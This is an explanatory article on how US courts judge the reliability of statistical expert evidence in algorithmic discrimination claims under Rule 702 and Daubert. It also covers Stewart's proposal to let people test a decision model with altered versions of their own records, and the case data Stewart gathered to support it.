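American judges can exclude expert evidence that they consider unreliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough facts or data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the evidence more likely than not meets these conditions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and how widely specialists accept it.

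In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp.* (2014), the EEOC argued that Kaplan's credit checks disadvantaged black applicants, but the agency had no record of the applicants' race. Its expert asked a small team to judge race from driving-licence photographs. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of this evidence, partly because nobody had tested the method. Estimating race from surnames and neighbourhoods should be easier to defend because researchers have measured its errors, but an expert would still have to show how those errors affect the estimated gap between groups.

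A gap decomposition can meet several of the *Daubert* criteria. An expert can test it on a model whose formula is known, such as the invented credit score, and give a margin of error for each contribution. A greater weakness is that there are no agreed standards for choosing a reference population or dividing rule, so an expert should justify these choices before seeing the results.

The Supreme Court held in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) that judges may also reject an opinion that goes too far beyond the data. An expert who has only measured the contribution of years at address can testify how large it is, but not that landlords are to blame for it.

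Courts can admit imperfect statistical evidence. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that leaving some relevant factors out of a regression normally affects how persuasive it is, not whether it is admissible. Judge Beeler likewise reminded the parties in *Mobley* that imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". British employment tribunals don't have to follow the ordinary rules on admissibility, so disputes there are more likely to be about how much weight to give an expert's evidence.

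### A right to test the model

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision never hire an expert, and some are looking for other ways to obtain evidence. Manasturean, in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, describes a suit against the hiring software company Eightfold AI. The applicants argue that its tools fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers see and dispute information in their credit files.

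Stewart proposes a broader set of evidentiary rights. People who receive an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own records to the model that made it and see how the score changes. They could do this without suing first, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how the model works. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the cut-off is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer would then have to justify the difference.

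To support the proposal, Stewart examined 168 legal cases from 19 countries, 120 of which had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 ended cases in which they had obtained some evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 in which they had none. Among claimants with evidence, the quality of the organisation's own explanation made almost no difference to whether they succeeded.

These figures don't show that access to evidence wins cases, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to avoid cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also classified the cases alone, counted settlements of $50,000 or more as successes, and treated claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. The argument for the proposal rests more on fairness, since people can't show that a decision was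 wrong if they can't check it.

The proposed right would be most useful for detecting disparate treatment and less useful for explaining a gap between groups. An applicant could work out the whole formula of the invented credit score with four queries, one for a starting score and one to change each input. The limit of 50 queries, which Stewart argues would stop people from mapping a model, wouldn't protect one this simple. The applicant would then know what each year at an address is worth, but not how much years at address contribute to the gap, because only the lender has the records of both groups.
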